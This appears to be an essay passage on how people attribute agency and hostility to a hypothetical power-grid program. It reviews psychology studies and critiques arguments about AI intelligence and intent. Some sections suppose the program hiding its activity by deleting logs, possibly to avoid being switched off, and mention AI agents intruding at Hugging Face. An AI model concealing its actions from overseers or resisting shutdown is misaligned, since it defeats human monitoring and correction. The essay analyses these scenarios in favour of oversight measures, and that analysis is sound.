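The psychologist Carey Morewedge found a similar difference when people have to decide whether an agent is involved at all. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) describes his experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants had to judge whether their partner was a human or a computer, and they said "human" more often after unusually mean offers than after unusually generous ones. They did so even when the human partners had no money at stake, so the result is hard to explain by an expectation that humans are greedy.

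In other experiments, participants gambled while another person might have been influencing the results. They suspected that person more when they lost than when they won, even though the experimenters had told them that wins and losses were equally likely. Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen* adds that their suspicion did not depend on whether they had expected to win. Morewedge suggests that people want to believe that somebody intended an outcome, and that they find it more satisfying to blame someone else than themselves.

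This tendency could make even a nonexistent program look hostile. Suppose that over 20 nights, chance alone produces ten unexpected blackouts and ten lucky escapes. The engineers attribute six of the blackouts to the program but only three of the escapes, so two-thirds of the nine actions in their file are harmful. To avoid this, they could use the switching records alone to decide which nights to attribute to the program, before looking up who lost power.

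Some evidence suggests the tendency starts very early. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed 40 six-month-old babies a toy horse trying to open a box. For half the babies, a mechanical claw helped lift the lid, and for the other half it pushed the lid shut. Each baby then watched the claw reach repeatedly for one of two toys, until the baby lost interest. The toys then swapped places, and the claw sometimes reached for the other toy. Babies tend to look longer at this kind of change when a human hand does the reaching, as if they had expected the hand to stick to its goal. The babies in this study looked longer at the change if the claw had shut the box, but not if it had helped open it.

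If the finding is right, a wish to avoid blame can't be the whole explanation, since babies presumably have no reputation to protect. But the evidence is rather weak, because the researchers started with 16 babies in each group, looked at the results, and then added four more to each. Hamlin and Baron disclose this and call it fairly common, but deciding whether to continue after seeing the results makes it easier to get a significant result by chance.

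A common explanation is that people evolved to see agents where there are none because it was safer. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's version, in which mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator does very little harm, but failing to recognize a real predator may be fatal.

### Attributing minds to AI

Much of the recent work on how people attribute minds to AI is about chatbots. Freire and colleagues coined the term *linguistic pareidolia* for people's tendency to sense a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds. They think it can happen even to people who know they are talking to a computer. The grid program writes nothing, so it can't have this effect, but the engineers do write about it. Freire and colleagues point out that a verb such as "says" can lead readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker. In an incident report,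 "the program refused to reopen line 6" could similarly lead readers to assume an intention, while "line 6 stayed closed" would leave open whether the program had one.

People differ in which mental capacities they attribute to an AI. Psychologists often separate *agency*, which includes planning and self-control, from *experience*, which includes pain and pleasure. An engineer convinced that the program plans ahead has no reason yet to think that it enjoys anything. Culture also seems to affect what people attribute. In one study that Freire and colleagues describe, participants judged scenes of people interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger beliefs in spirits or life in objects were readier to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Western participants with stronger beliefs of this kind were readier to attribute emotion, but not thought.

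None of this shows that the engineers are wrong about the grid program. People who see agents too readily will still be right when there is one, and the intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents. If the engineers learn that their impressions are unreliable, they should give those impressions less weight and move back towards the odds they started with, but they have no reason to go below those odds.

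Another response is to score how far a system behaves as if it has intentions, rather than ask whether it has them. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scores from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average puts the system at one of five levels, and a higher level calls for more human oversight. They say nobody has yet validated the proposal.

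The scale avoids a yes-or-no question, but the engineers would still have trouble using it. *Volition* means starting things without being told to, and the engineers don't know what anyone has told the grid program to do. Suppose they give it 4 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 3 for commitment and 3 for coherence. The average is 2.4 (level 2) if somebody instructs it every morning and it scores 0 for volition, but 3.2 (level 3) if nobody does and it scores 4. None of the five scores measures goodwill or ill will, so a program at the highest level could be benevolent, malevolent or indifferent.

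### "If it were intelligent, it would have spoken"

An assumption is easier to spot when someone writes out every step of the argument that uses it. The engineer who thinks that silence rules out intelligence needs something like this:

1. If the program is intelligent, it can compose a message that people would recognise.
2. It has a way to send one.
3. It has a reason to send one. (Unsupported.)
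4. If it had sent one, the engineers would know.
5. They know of no message.
6. So the program is not intelligent.

The engineers can investigate steps 1, 2 and 4. But intelligence doesn't support step 3, because talking to people may not help the program achieve any of its goals. For example, AlphaGo won 60 games under the name Master without announcing its identity.

Step 3 may seem obvious because most people would want to talk if they woke up inside a power grid. The argument would be stronger if it relied on a fact about the program instead of that feeling. Suppose the engineers found that the program had tried hundreds of times to use a broken line that only a repair crew can fix. They could then argue that an intelligent program with a working channel would probably have asked for a repair. That argument might still fail, but each step would have some evidence behind it.

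### "It hides, so it is hostile"

Suppose the engineers discover that the program deletes its own log files every night. One of them argues:

1. The program deletes its logs.
2. It does this to stop people from finding out what it is doing.
3. Only a hostile program would want to stop people from finding out. (Unsupported.)
4. So the program is hostile.

The word "hides" combines the first two steps, so people who hear the short version may not notice that step 2 is a separate claim. Many programs delete old logs to save disk space. The engineers can test step 2 by giving the program plenty of space, or by checking whether it deletes more when they monitor it more closely. They can't support step 2 by saying that hostile programs hide things, because they are still trying to find out whether this program is hostile.

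Even if step 2 is true, step 3 is a false dilemma between openness and hostility. A benevolent program might hide because it expects the engineers to switch it off, and so might a program that cares only about transformers. Suppose a hostile program would hide with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.4. If the engineers thought there was a 10% chance that the program was hostile, learning that it was hiding should raise their estimate to about 18%, so the program would still be much more likely to be harmless.

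An engineer who uses both this argument and the previous one also contradicts themselves by treating the program's silence as proof of stupidity in one and of cunning in the other.

### "Anything that intelligent must be good", or dangerous

Two engineers may agree that the program is brilliant and draw opposite conclusions.

| Step | "It must be good" | "It must be dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program is very intelligent | The program is very intelligent |
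| 2 | Anything very intelligent knows what is right | Anything very intelligent usually gets what it wants |
| 3 (unsupported) | Anything that knows what is right does it | What this program wants conflicts with what people want |
| 4 | So it will do what is right | So it will harm people |

The two arguments start from the same observation, so the difference between them comes from their third steps, which are both about what the program is trying to achieve.

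The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, counts against step 3 on the left. It does not establish step 3 on the right, though people sometimes cite it for that, because "almost any goal" includes plenty of harmless ones. Instrumental convergence on gathering resources is a better argument for conflict, but it works best for a program that can always use more electricity, computers or control. The engineers don't know whether theirs can, and a program whose only goal is to keep one transformer below 90°C may already have all the resources it needs.

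The right-hand argument can also seem stronger than it is because "dangerous" can mean either "able to do great harm" or "likely to do great harm". A program that controls the main switches is dangerous in the first sense whatever it wants, so the engineers need step 3 only to show that it is dangerous in the second. If they prove the first and then rely on the second, they have skipped step 3, which is the difficult part.

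### "We cannot tell, so assume the worst"

This argument is attractive because it seems to admit ignorance and be careful at the same time:

1. The engineers can't tell whether the program is hostile.
2. If it is hostile and they do nothing, people will suffer a great loss.
3. Anyone who can't rule out a great loss should believe that it is coming. (Unsupported.)
4. So the engineers should believe that the program is hostile.

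The size of a loss doesn't make it more likely. A flood that would destroy a town is no more probable than one that would stop a foot short and destroy only the mill. Danaher considered the conclusion that people should stop all AI research if an AI *could* already be deceiving them. That conclusion seems to need a step similar to treating a larger loss as more likely, though it is about what to do rather than what to believe.

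People may accept step 3 because they confuse it with a sound rule about action. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. If $p$ is the probability of the loss, the precaution saves $100p$ on average, so it is worth taking when

$$100p>1,\quad\text{that is, when } p>1\%$$

A precaution that costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ is worth taking when $p$ is above $C/L$. If the precaution would work only half the time, $p$ has to be twice as high, or 2% in this example. An engineer who thinks there is a 3% chance that the program is hostile should therefore pay for the precaution, even though, like fire insurance, it will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

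*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives an example with a gain instead of a loss. A gamble pays $10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise costs $1. Anyone offered it should be 99% sure of losing the dollar but should still accept, because the gamble is worth about $99 on average.

They also tested whether people's choices follow the costs. In an experiment with 670 people in Zurich, the players guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a probability of 1/3, and each player saw a private clue that was right 60% of the time. A player who sees a red clue and knows nothing else should put the probability of red at

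$$\frac{\tfrac13\times0.6}{\tfrac13\times0.6+\tfrac23\times0.4}\approx 43\%$$

In some sessions, the penalty for a wrong guess was the same in either state, so that player should guess blue. In others, the penalty was twice as large when the state was red. Guessing red is then the better choice whenever the probability of red is above 1/3, so the same player, still at 43%, should guess red. People did guess red much more often when the penalties were unequal, so they made fewer mistakes when the state was red and more when it was blue.

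Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger people's supposed tendency to see agents where there are none. They described gains and losses in the red state to some players as "We will reward you" and "We will punish you", instead of saying that the player's income would rise or fall. The wording had no detectable effect on the players' guesses. The tendency could still exist, since a few words on a screen may be too weak to trigger it. But people who treat every rustle as a predator may just be taking a precaution that takes little effort, without believing that a predator is there.

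### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a related point about science in 1953. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

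Similarly, the engineers could reasonably let the grid program run a few street lights after a month of good behaviour, but refuse to let it control the hospital's power supply without much better evidence. They could make both decisions from the same records and with the same estimate of the probability that the program is hostile.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability still has to accept that the figure is right. Jeffrey's arrangement would suit the grid fairly well, since the engineers could report 5% and let the managers decide what to do with the switches. But the engineers would still have to decide when they had investigated enough to give a figure, and they should investigate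 for longer if a mistake could kill people.

"Assume the worst" can also lead people to choose the wrong precaution. Suppose a hostile program would cause a loss of 100, and the engineers can prevent this either by adding a manual override, which counts as a loss of 1, or by switching the program off. Switching it off loses nothing if the program is hostile, but if it is harmless, the extra blackouts cause a loss of 30. If $p$ is the probability that the program is hostile, the override is worth adding when $p$ is above 1%, while switching the program off is better than doing nothing only if $100p>30(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 23%. At 5%, the engineers should add the override and leave the program running. An engineer who had convinced herself that the program was certainly hostile would see no reason to leave it on.

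The worst case is also not always clear. The program may be planning to black out the region next winter, in which case the engineers should switch it off today. Or it may be the only thing preventing a blackout, and switching it off would cause one by tonight.
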